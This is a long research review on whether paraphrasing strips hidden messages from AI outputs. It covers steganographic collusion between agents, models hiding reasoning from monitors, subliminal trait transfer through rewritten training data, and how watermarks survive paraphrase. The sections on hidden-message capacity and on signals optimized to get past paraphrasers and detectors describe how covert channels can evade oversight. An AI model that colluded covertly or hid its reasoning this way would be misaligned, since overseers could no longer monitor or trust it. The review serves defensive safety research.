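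Changes to the system around the model can also help. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four such defenses reduced the success rate of attacks on a team of six agents from 31.2% to 4.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the worm completely. But none of the public OpenClaw configurations they examined had the controls needed to break the cycle of infection switched on.

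## What paraphrasing removes from hidden messages

Paraphrasing works poorly against injected instructions, but it should work much better against steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. The sender and receiver share a code that gives certain features of the text a second meaning. If the code depends on wording, spacing or punctuation, a model that keeps the ordinary meaning and changes everything else should destroy the hidden message.

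Researchers worry that an agent could use steganography to pass confidential information to another agent in messages that a monitor approves, or that a model could use it to hide steps of its reasoning from the people who check it. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) showed that hidden reasoning is possible in principle. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's views, which the model had to infer from a short biography. It matched those views 54% of the time when it answered directly and 80% of the time when its choice of wording could carry an intermediate result.

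*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) sorts hidden messages by what carries them: form (layout and characters), syntax (word choice and sentence structure) or meaning (for example, which facts a text includes and how favourably it presents them).

### The limit set by meaning

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, proved a limit on what even a perfect paraphraser can remove. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, credits their theorem and writes the argument as a chain:

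$$Y \to Z \to M \to P$$

Here $Y$ is the hidden message, $Z$ is the text that contains it, $M$ is the text's meaning and $P$ is the paraphrase. An ideal paraphraser works only from the meaning and never sees the hidden message. By the data processing inequality,

$$I(Y;P \mid X) \leq I(Y;M \mid X) \leq H(M \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the public context, such as the question that the text answers. $H(M \mid X)$ is the semantic entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the text's meaning is to someone who knows the context.

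If an agent has to report whether a shop is open, and everyone already knows that it is, an honest report can have only one meaning. The semantic entropy is therefore zero, and no hidden message survives paraphrasing. If the agent has to recommend one of eight equally good restaurants, the semantic entropy is three bits. The choice of restaurant can carry up to three bits through any number of perfect paraphrases, because each one names the same restaurant.

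A paraphraser has to change the meaning of a text to remove this kind of signal, and Motwani and colleagues explain that this can harm the task. An agent's plan may put one job before another because of an event the paraphraser can't observe, so it can't distinguish a necessary order from a signal.

The theorem covers only ideal paraphrasers. A real paraphraser sees the original wording and may copy some of it, so more of a hidden message can survive than the meaning alone would carry.

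### Three bits per kilobyte

In an early study, Roger and Greenblatt measured how much of a hidden message survives a real paraphraser. They used six schemes to hide messages in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 math problems. In most tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them, because a weaker model is less likely to recognize a hidden message and preserve it.

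Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits in each answer without a noticeable loss of quality. One paraphrase almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to about 3 bits per kilobyte. This overstates the capacity, because their answers averaged between 748 and 1,310 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is 1.5 to 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit per answer through the paraphrase.

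Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of the math answers, but it lowered the scores of answers to general instructions by 8%.

Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities. The table shows what the same rate would allow in longer texts.

| Amount of paraphrased text | Hidden bits | What they could specify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte, a short email | 3 | one of 8 options |
| 10 kilobytes, a long article | 30 | one of about a billion options |
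| 43 kilobytes | 129 | a 128-bit encryption key |
| 1 megabyte, about two novels | 3,000 | 375 characters of plain text |
| 1 gigabyte | 3 million | 375,000 characters, a short novel |

The totals are the same for many short messages as for one long text, so an agent that sends a thousand short emails could pass on a brief hidden note. These totals are upper limits, because the sender and receiver would also have to deal with errors, and the receiver would have to see every message.

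The risk from a hidden channel of 3 bits per kilobyte depends on its use. A model that hides its reasoning has to fit the hidden steps into the answer it is writing, and Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this rate would make doing so mostly useless. But a single bit can be enough to coordinate two agents. In Denamganaï's simulated market, each message from one seller carried one hidden bit, which signaled whether another seller should keep or lower its price.

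An average of 2 bits can also mean that a message occasionally gets through whole. Two of the six schemes used 30-bit messages. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the whole message came through, and treated every other case as a total loss. By their formula, an average of 2 bits means that about 8% of the 30-bit messages arrived intact. If the message were a password, occasionally leaking all of it would be far more worrying than leaking 2 bits in every answer.

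The six schemes were also fairly simple, and nobody had trained a model to get messages past the paraphraser. Denamganaï cites later work by Mathew and colleagues (2025) in which one-bit signals optimized against paraphrasing still got through more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Ordinary and aggressive paraphrasing

Anwar and colleagues compared the three classes of hidden message directly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to decode each summary into a decision to accept or reject the loan. In this invented setting, nationality fully determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time.

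The researchers tested two channels of each class, with 1,000 new summaries per channel. The untrained version of the same model paraphrased each summary once with each of two prompts. The ordinary prompt was to keep every detail and not shorten the text. The aggressive prompt was to disrupt anything that could carry a hidden message, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, without changing the content.

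Before paraphrasing, the decoder made the correct decision every time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards, and what share of the paraphrases a model judged to have kept the content.

| Carrier of the message | Decoder correct, ordinary | Decoder correct, aggressive | Content kept, ordinary | Content kept, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form, channel 1 | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Form, channel 2 | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
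| Syntax, channel 1 | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Syntax, channel 2 | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Meaning, channel 1 | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
| Meaning, channel 2 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |

The ordinary paraphraser fully disrupted only one channel. The aggressive one disrupted all four that depended on form or syntax, but hardly affected the two that depended on meaning, as the theorem would predict. The aggressive paraphraser damaged the content of 16% of summaries overall, compared with 3% for the ordinary one.

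Low accuracy doesn't prove that a signal is gone. A decoder that is right 38% of the time on a yes-or-no decision would be right 62% of the time if it reversed every answer. The rewritten summaries therefore still contained some information about the decision, although it may have come from the applicants' finances. The decoders had also learned from unparaphrased summaries, so a receiver trained on paraphrased ones might recover more. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that paraphrasing cut recovery from 98.8% to 45% (chance was 25%) over a channel that two agents had already established. They also found that agents still formed channels when paraphrasing was present from the start.

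Paraphrasing introduced some errors that could change a loan decision. An income of $11,457 became "more than $11,000", and 12 years became "a decade and a half". One paraphrase relabelled annual expenses as monthly without changing the amount, which made them twelve times too high.

To measure how paraphrasing affects decisions, Anwar and colleagues trained another model to assess loans from summaries with no hidden message. After aggressive paraphrasing, its overall accuracy fell from 69% to 66%. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on loans it should have rejected, but rose from 71% to 74% on loans it should have accepted. The vaguer paraphrases left out some of the high expenses and other details that counted against applicants.

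The content scores may be too high or too low, because each comes from only 100 pairs of texts and the judge was the same model that wrote the paraphrases.

### Why formal features survive

The ordinary paraphraser mostly rearranged existing phrases. Depending on the channel, 27% to 54% of its two-word sequences were new, compared with 68% to 84% for the aggressive paraphraser. Its prompt also included an instruction to preserve the text's structure, so it was unlikely to change the layout much.

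A prompt that tells a model to preserve content can also preserve a hidden message, because when it is unclear whether a feature is content, keeping it is the safer choice. For example, a numbered list may indicate a required order, or the author may just have liked numbered lists.

A paraphraser can change a feature without removing the information it carries. Suppose a paraphraser always replaced each of two synonyms with the other. The wording would change, but a reader who knew about the swap could still tell which word the original had used.

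Other features are much more easily lost in paraphrasing. Denamganaï chose one that paraphrasing was expected to destroy, and a single paraphrase by Qwen2.5-7B changed it in 236 of 240 messages. The same model judged that 231 of the paraphrases kept the meaning. The seller that knew the code set considerably different prices when it received paraphrased messages, while an uninvolved agent in the same position behaved as before. Paraphrasing therefore disrupted the code without noticeably changing how an ordinary reader understood the messages.

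A simple program removes some signals better than a paraphrase does. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a filter that deletes invisible characters. It stopped all 104 messages that depended on such characters and left the visible words unchanged, but it had no effect on messages carried by word choice. They warn that character filters need testing on text in different languages. A program that gave every text the same layout should remove signals in the layout, but it could also remove formatting that readers need.

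### Rewriting everything or only suspicious text

Rewriting every message adds delay and risks changing legitimate content. A system could instead rewrite only the messages a detector flags, but the defense then also depends on the detector.

Dimgba and Williams tested this with two channels based on word choice. They used 104 responses from small models, each in a clean version and with a hidden message in each channel. Another small model, Gemma-2-2B, rewrote the responses. The table shows how many messages a receiver could no longer recover in full after the rewriting, and how many clean responses the rewriting changed.

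| When the system rewrote a response | Messages stopped, easily detected channel | Messages stopped, subtler channel | Clean responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flagged it | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flagged it | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The cautious detector flagged only one of the subtler channel's messages, so rewriting was almost useless against that channel, and a better paraphraser would not have changed this.

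The subtler channel could carry only one to four bits per response, so the detector had little to find. The test also counted a message as stopped if the receiver failed to recover all of it, so partial information might still have leaked.

Averages can understate how much rewriting changes clean text. In a smaller test with 48 clean responses, the sensitive detector triggered 16 rewrites. The average embedding similarity between the original and delivered responses was 0.99, but this included the 32 unchanged responses. For the 16 rewritten responses it was 0.96, which is still weak evidence of their accuracy.

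### Whether a second or third paraphrase helps

The tests above paraphrased each message only once. No published experiment appears to follow a hidden message through several paraphrases in a row, so the effect of further paraphrasing must be partly inferred.

An ideal paraphraser would remove everything except the meaning in its first pass. A second pass would also have to preserve the meaning, so it would have nothing left to remove. Extra passes can help only by removing what an imperfect paraphraser left behind.

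Another paraphrase should remove most of what is left of a signal that survived earlier passes by chance, but it will probably preserve a signal carried by a feature the model tends to leave unchanged.

Dimgba and Williams provide a little evidence on this. They made three separate rewrites of each of the 104 messages in the subtler channel, with some randomness in word choice. The hidden message survived in 10 of the 312 rewrites (3.2%). If survival were independent from one rewrite to the next, about 0.1% of messages would survive two successive rewrites.

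But the ten survivals came from only seven messages, so two or three messages must have survived more than once. If survivals were independent, we would expect about 0.3 such messages. A message that survived one rewrite survived another 30% or 40% of the time (the published totals fit either figure), roughly ten times the overall rate. At that rate, about 1% of messages would survive two rewrites in a row, instead of 0.1%. This is only weak evidence about chains, because the counts are very small and the rewrites all started from the same original.

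*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar slowdown in signal loss when text containing watermarks, which are statistical patterns that identify generated text, is paraphrased repeatedly. For three kinds of watermark, the detection score fell from at least 0.99 to between 0.87 and 0.90 after one paraphrase, and to between 0.80 and 0.87 after three, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison with hidden messages is loose, because a receiver has to read the message rather than just detect that it is there.

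Ordinary paraphrase chains also change the text most at the first step. Further passes may still remove some signals hidden in word choice, because different wordings can end up in the same repeating cycle of paraphrases. A signal could survive every pass if it is carried by a layout that the model is told to keep or a fact that the paraphrase has to preserve.

Each paraphrase can also damage the content. In Anwar and colleagues' test, an aggressive paraphrase left 84% of summaries intact. If each pass preserved the same share of the summaries still intact, 59% would remain intact after three passes. The ordinary paraphraser left 97% intact in one pass, which would mean 91% after three. The actual losses may be smaller because some summaries are probably easier to damage than others.

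A second pass with different instructions would probably have more effect than repeating the first, as it did for anxious posts in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. Putting the text into a standard layout and then paraphrasing it once might remove more than paraphrasing it twice with the same instructions, but nobody seems to have tested this on hidden messages.

### When paraphrasing serves as a test

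According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic used paraphrasing to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 hides useful information in its written reasoning. In this method, researchers have another model paraphrase the reasoning. They then train one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases. If both copies perform equally well, hidden information was probably not important to the model's performance.

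Anwar and colleagues argue that either result is ambiguous. If the copies perform equally well, the hidden information may have survived the paraphrase, as it did in most of the loan channels under the ordinary prompt. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a hidden message or simply damaged the reasoning. This criticism is convincing for signals carried by meaning, which a good paraphrase has to keep. For other signals, its strength depends on how closely the loan summaries resemble real reasoning. The researchers trained the loan model to use clear, known codes, and they acknowledge that codes that emerge on their own may be noisier and easier to disrupt. Mathematical reasoning may also leave fewer choices of meaning than a loan summary does.

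### Leaving the sender less to choose

A paraphrase can't remove information carried by a text's meaning, but a defender can try to limit the meanings the sender can choose from. Roger and Greenblatt tested one way to do this by showing the paraphraser both the question and the answer and telling it to keep only information relevant to the question. On math problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality. They also scored better than explanations GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote after seeing only GPT-4's final answer, so the paraphraser was using the original reasoning.

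This works only if the paraphraser can identify what is unnecessary. A weaker model may be unable to replace a sophisticated example with an equally good one, or to determine whether two steps in a program can be safely swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing the sender for unusual choices when a standard one would do, which lowers $H(M \mid X)$ before the text reaches the paraphraser. The drawback is that the sender can no longer use an unusual example even when it is the best one.

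Anwar and colleagues also tried to make a hidden message readable instead of deleting it. They had trained a model to use code words when reasoning about sequences of coin flips. They then trained a small paraphraser, Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite this reasoning so that a model without the code could use it equally well. The training penalized changes to the first model's answers. This nearly eliminated the first model's advantage in using the reasoning, mostly by helping the model without the code. A paraphraser without this training goal did not have the same effect.

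The information was already in the text, and the paraphrase only made it easier to use. This approach avoids part of the conflict between removing a signal and preserving content, since the useful information stays where a monitor can read it. But the training relied on a task with known answers and access to a model that understood the code, and a defender facing an unknown code may have neither.

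## How a rewriting model passes on its own traits

A paraphrase can remove a hidden message because the rewriting model chooses new words. Those choices depend on the model as well as the text, so the paraphrase also gains a signal that the original did not contain. Let $\theta$ be the state of the model, meaning its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and any background instructions. If models in different states would reword the same text differently, then

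$$I(s_1; \theta \mid s_0) > 0$$

where $s_0$ is the original and $s_1$ the paraphrase. The data processing inequality allows this, since it limits only what a later text can reveal about the original.

The signal can be far too weak to see in one sentence but still detectable over many word choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model told to love dolphins picks one of two synonyms 52% of the time, while an otherwise identical model picks it 50% of the time. Over 10,000 such choices, the first model would use the word about 5,200 times and the second about 5,000, and chance usually moves each count by only about 50.

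In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that doesn't mention them, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that referred to owls and trained another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than an untrained copy. Harmful behaviour could also pass from teacher to student through numbers.

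### Faithful paraphrases that change a student

Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether a preference can pass through paraphrases whose meaning is fixed. They used 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. The teacher, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, wrote 15 or 16 versions of each sentence. Its background instructions were to love a certain animal and think about it all the time, but its task was to paraphrase faithfully and add nothing.

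A second model scored the faithfulness of each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also discarded paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "dive" for dolphins. A third model rechecked the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected only about 2% of those that had passed.

The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases by a neutral teacher, which was not told to love anything. In another test, the teachers paraphrased sentences hostile to the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table shows how often each student named the animal.

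| Animal and type of sentence | No training | Neutral teacher | Teacher told to love the animal | Difference between teachers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 |
| Dolphin, hostile | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 |
| Eagle, unrelated | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 |
| Eagle, hostile | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 |
| Owl, unrelated | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 |
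| Elephant, unrelated | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Wolf, unrelated | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |

Only two of the five preferences, for dolphins and eagles, were passed on strongly. The owl result could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Measuring in points exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because rarely chosen animals have less room to show a difference. The share for wolves rose to about 60% above its neutral level, similar to the increase for dolphins, but the wolf estimate is far less certain.

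The student picked up the teacher's preference for dolphins even from text that insulted them. Frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain this, because a neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults left the student's preference almost unchanged. The dolphin-loving teacher occasionally softened an insult, changing "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters", for example, but the researchers found only seven softened or reversed sentences, 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they checked.

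A slant too slight for a judge to notice in any one sentence is harder to rule out. No humans checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, and the keyword filter did not cover "coastline", a word that only the dolphin-loving teacher used. Gisler and colleagues accept that subtle differences in meaning may remain.

Summaries can pass on preferences too. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B summarize news stories while instructed to love an animal, removed references to the animal, and trained copies of the model on 10,000 examples. Copies trained on summaries from a model told to love whales chose whales almost 100% of the time, but a love of giraffes did not pass on at all. A summarizer chooses which facts to keep as well as how to word them, so the content may carry part of the preference.

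### The steering-vector explanation

A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour, such as talking like a pirate. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats works much like a steering vector, and that a student model trained on text written under that instruction learns a similar vector.

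They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference that the instruction makes:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{love cats}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, such as to continue a sequence of numbers, and $h$ is the model's activations when it reads the instruction and the request. The student's vector is the average difference between the activations of the trained student and the original model, both given a neutral instruction. During training on the teacher's numbers, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Training on a neutral teacher's numbers produced almost no alignment.

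To find out whether the vectors cause the preference, the researchers tested whether each was sufficient to produce it and necessary for it.

| Question | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher's vector sufficient? | Added it in place of the instruction, then trained a student on the output | The student acquired the preference |
| Is the teacher's vector necessary? | Kept the instruction but removed the vector while the teacher wrote | The student acquired almost none of the preference |
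| Is the student's vector sufficient? | Added it to the original model without any training | The model showed the preference |
| Is the student's vector necessary? | Undid the change along this vector in the trained student | More than half of the preference disappeared |

After running these tests on number sequences, the researchers repeated them on paraphrases, with Llama-3.1-8B as both teacher and student and a love of tigers as the trait. The teacher reworded a public collection of instructions and answers, and the researchers filtered the results to remove subtle references to tigers. The student again picked up the preference, and both vectors were again largely sufficient and necessary.

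This replication on another model is valuable because Gisler and colleagues' margins of error reflect differences between questions, not between training runs. Runs can differ a lot. When Blank and colleagues trained six student models on numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats, the students chose cats 67.7% of the time on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 86%.

The explanation also predicts which preferences are not passed on. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector could not make even the original Qwen2.5-7B favour the animal, and no student learned to favour it. Egan and colleagues used the same model, which may be why their giraffe summaries had no effect.

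Adding a vector changes many of a model's choices. Some changes concern cats, and others are side effects specific to that model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. A filter removes the references to cats but leaves the side effects. A student model with the same internal structure can reproduce the side effects by learning the same vector, which also makes it prefer cats.

A small shift in how often a model picks each number can be enough to pass on a preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher model's sequences, then filled new sequences with random numbers drawn at those frequencies. In small Pythia models, these sequences passed on 40 to 92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own. In OLMo models they passed on only 5 to 36% as much, so the order of the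 numbers or how well they fit the request must often matter too.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) gives a similar explanation, in which small differences in the teacher's text gradually push the student along a trait's direction. Limiting this drift during training reduced one student's rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. However, Blank and colleagues found that removing a single vector from the student left part of the preference in place, so they don't claim that the vector explains everything.

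### Training on a text and reading it

In all these experiments, training on the text changed the student's weights. In an ordinary rewriting chain, each model only reads the previous text, and its weights stay the same. The experiments therefore don't show that a model starts to prefer dolphins after reading a paraphrase by a model that prefers them. The danger arises when a developer collects rewritten text and trains a model on it.

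How strongly a student picks up its teacher's traits depends on the training method and the amount of text. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student chose cats 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on to the model, but 3% of the time when it adjusted every weight. With 500,000 sequences, both methods passed on the preference strongly. This corrects Blank and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning occurs only when training adjusts a small add-on. A small trial could therefore miss a preference that a full training run would pass on.

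### Teachers and students from different models

The teacher and student in the paraphrase experiments were copies of the same model. Blank and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B did not pass on a preference for cats to smaller or larger Qwen2.5 models through numbers it generated. Those models' preference for cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 points. The preference also did not pass between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

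Skills may also pass only to students built from the same model as the teacher. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers improved letter counting by 16.8 points in a student built from the same model, but didn't improve it in a student from the Nemotron family.

Preferences can also pass between different models, but less reliably. Tang and colleagues trained many students under different settings and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points and a maximum of 18.9. These were small models learning from numbers, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often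 required training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

Ordinary text can carry a preference across model families more easily. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that preferences passed between different models through answers to everyday requests, and that paraphrasing every answer with another model did not reliably remove them. Feng and colleagues report that later work attributes this to faint traces of meaning in the answers, which people and models can often identify. A faithful paraphrase would preserve these traces, as it would a deliberate message carried by meaning.

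### Choosing the rewriter

No published experiment appears to have had a neutral model reword the paraphrases from Gisler and colleagues' study. As with deliberate hidden messages, rewording might remove only some of the traits carried by the first model's word choices. In a long chain, the last model's traits would probably show most strongly, because that model chooses the final words.

Rewording only the requests in the training data is less promising, because it leaves the teacher's answers unchanged. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tried this on mathematical reasoning in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, and students still acquired the preference in many cases. Penalizing students for departing from the original model's predictions, most strongly early in training, worked better. It reduced the average rise in preference from 3.3 to 0.85 points and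 kept most of the improvement in mathematics.

Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties on change strengthened subliminal learning. The two studies may disagree partly because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) that passed on the most preference under each penalty, while Yanagisawa and colleagues kept the rate fixed. A penalty may therefore work only at some learning rates.

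Developers who paraphrase training data to clean it may contaminate it with the rewriter's own traits. The riskiest rewriter is a copy of the model that will train on the text, especially if the copy's background instructions or earlier training gave it an unwanted trait. A rewriter from another model family should pass on less through wording alone, but could still slant the meaning. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the rewriter directly for unwanted traits and recording which model produced the data.

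A neutral rewriter may have effects of its own. In one experiment, training a student model on neutral paraphrases of unrelated sentences raised its preference for eagles from 13.6% to 18.9%. The original sentences or the training itself could also have caused this increase. Training another student model on the unparaphrased sentences would help separate these effects from the rewriter's influence.

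Direct tests work only for traits that someone thinks to test. Egan and colleagues therefore looked for a trait without knowing what it was. They trained separate copies of a model on different kinds of text from one teacher, such as lists of names, mathematical reasoning and news summaries, and compared the changes in the weights. Skills varied with the task, but the trait changed the weights in much the same way each time. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is

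$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

which gives most weight to changes that are consistent across tasks. Removing this direction from a student suppressed its animal preference with little loss of performance on the task. Pushing a student far along the direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which shows a developer what the trait is. Egan and colleagues tested only one model and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, so the method might miss a trait that appears only in certain situations.

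## Tracing rewritten text to its source

Suppose a journalist writes an article about a vote on the Riverside libraries, one model condenses it, and a second model rewords the summary for a newsletter. Asking where the newsletter text came from could mean asking which model wrote the words, who the original author was, or which document supplied the content. For an ordinary article, the same evidence can often be used to answer more than one of these questions, but after rewriting they have to be considered separately. The second model chose the words, the journalist did the reporting, and the facts came from the journalist's article, although a rival paper's story about the same vote would contain most of them too.

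A watermark in the choice of words can identify the model that generated a text, the writing style can point to an author, and a combination of facts can point to a source document. Some of these features survive more rounds of paraphrasing than others.

### How a green-list watermark works

A model's word choices carry a faint, unintended trace of the model. A watermark makes the trace stronger and gives its owner a key to recognize it. In a green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a program combines a secret key with the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the probability of every green token. The lists change from one position to the next, so the text doesn't visibly favour particular words. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

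Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $\gamma$ the share of the vocabulary that is green, and $g$ the number of green tokens in the text. The score is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text contains than unmarked text would on average, and the denominator is how much the green count usually varies by chance. Detectors often require a score above 4. Unmarked text would exceed this about three times in 100,000 if each token were green independently of the others.

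For example, take a text of 200 tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$, of which 140 are green. About 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so $z$ is 5.7. If a paraphrase keeps 30% of the excess of 40, 112 tokens are green and $z$ falls to 1.7, a score that about one in 22 unmarked texts would reach. In a paraphrased text ten times as long, the excess is 120 and the standard deviation is 22.4, so $z$ is 5.4. Longer texts are easier to detect because the excess grows in proportion to length, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of length.

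Paraphrasing removes so much of the excess of green tokens because each green list depends on the previous token. A green token that survives is certain to still count as green only if the token before it also survives. If a paraphrase kept each token with probability 0.55, independently of the others, it would keep only about 30% of neighbouring pairs. In the new pairs, the second token would be green about half the time, as in any unmarked text.

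If each round of paraphrasing keeps a fraction $r$ of the excess, reaching the same score after $k$ rounds takes $1/r^{2k}$ times as much text. With $r = 0.3$, each round multiplies the required length by about 11.

| Paraphrases | Share of tokens that are green | Tokens needed for an expected score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100 |
| 1 | 56% | 1,100 |
| 2 | 51.8% | 12,300 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 137,000 |

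After three rounds of paraphrasing, a detector would need a text as long as a novel. It would still find the watermark only about half the time, because actual scores vary around the expected score.

### Detection after several rounds

In practice, the later rounds do less damage than this calculation suggests. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested watermarks for models whose weights anyone can download. Users of such a model could skip a watermarking step applied when it picks tokens, so the researchers train the pattern into the weights. They compared an earlier green-list method with their own, OpenMark, which adjusts the detection rule during training to match what the model has learned. Qwen3.5-9B paraphrased 200-token texts from Llama-3-8B, and each detector used a threshold that should flag 1% of human texts.

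| Share of marked texts detected | Earlier green-list method | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 83% | 92% |
| One paraphrase | 25% | 32% |
| Three paraphrases | 12% | 17% |

If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread after every round, these rates imply that the first paraphrase removed about half of the signal and each later one removed only about 15% of what was left. Tracing text after three rounds would then require about eight times as much text as tracing the original, compared with 64 times if every round halved the signal. The first paraphrase in a chain also changes the wording most, and the word pairs that survive it are probably ones the model tends not to change.

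Detection also declines slowly over longer chains. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) paraphrased watermarked passages of 1,500 tokens up to eight times in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the ordinary score detected 42% of the passages after one round and 24% after eight.

According to the formula, texts more than seven times as long as those in the *OpenMarkX* test should have done much better than 25% after one paraphrase. The improvement was much smaller than expected, so the paraphraser and the strength of the watermark must also have a large effect.

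Mansouri and colleagues also built a detector that caught 84% after one round of paraphrasing and 64% after eight. It scores each short stretch of text separately, because a paraphrase may leave one passage nearly intact while rewriting the next. It also has a model paraphrase the text further and measures how much the scores change. They should change less for a paragraph with a surviving watermark than for one whose green tokens are there by chance.

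The unmarked texts in this comparison were originally written by people, and human text tends to change more than machine text when a model first paraphrases it. The detector may therefore be responding partly to signs of machine writing rather than to the mark. Testing it on unmarked text from the same model would separate the two explanations.

The paraphraser mattered here too. With Gemma-7B, the ordinary score's AUC was 56.5% after one round and 53.0% after eight. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random marked text above a random unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The new detector's AUC fell from 83.5% after one round to 72.9% after seven. The ordinary score may be somewhat better than its AUC suggests, because all its published values are multiples of 0.05 points, as they would be if the program had computed them from only yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 texts of each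 kind.

Eight rounds also damage the text. Similarity in meaning to the original was at least 0.85 for the first three rounds but 0.68 after the eighth, so results for one to three rounds are more relevant to people who want a usable paraphrase.

### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

A watermark could last longer if it depended on what each sentence means instead of its exact words. SemStamp, an earlier method of this kind, uses the previous sentence to determine which sentence embeddings count as green. The language model then writes candidates for the next sentence until one has a green embedding. Rewording a sentence changes its embedding only slightly, so the sentence usually stays green.

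But paraphrasers also split and merge sentences. When one sentence becomes two, the sentence after them has a different predecessor, so the detector checks it against the wrong set of embeddings. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that most paraphrases by GPT-3.5 changed the number of sentences.

AliMark therefore relies on the owner's secret sequence of bits, eight for each sentence, instead of on the previous sentence. The model writes 64 candidates for every sentence. A program converts the meaning of each candidate into eight bits and picks the one that best matches the next eight bits of the sequence. If the bits were random, at least one candidate would match all eight only about 22% of the time, so the program often has to accept a partial match.

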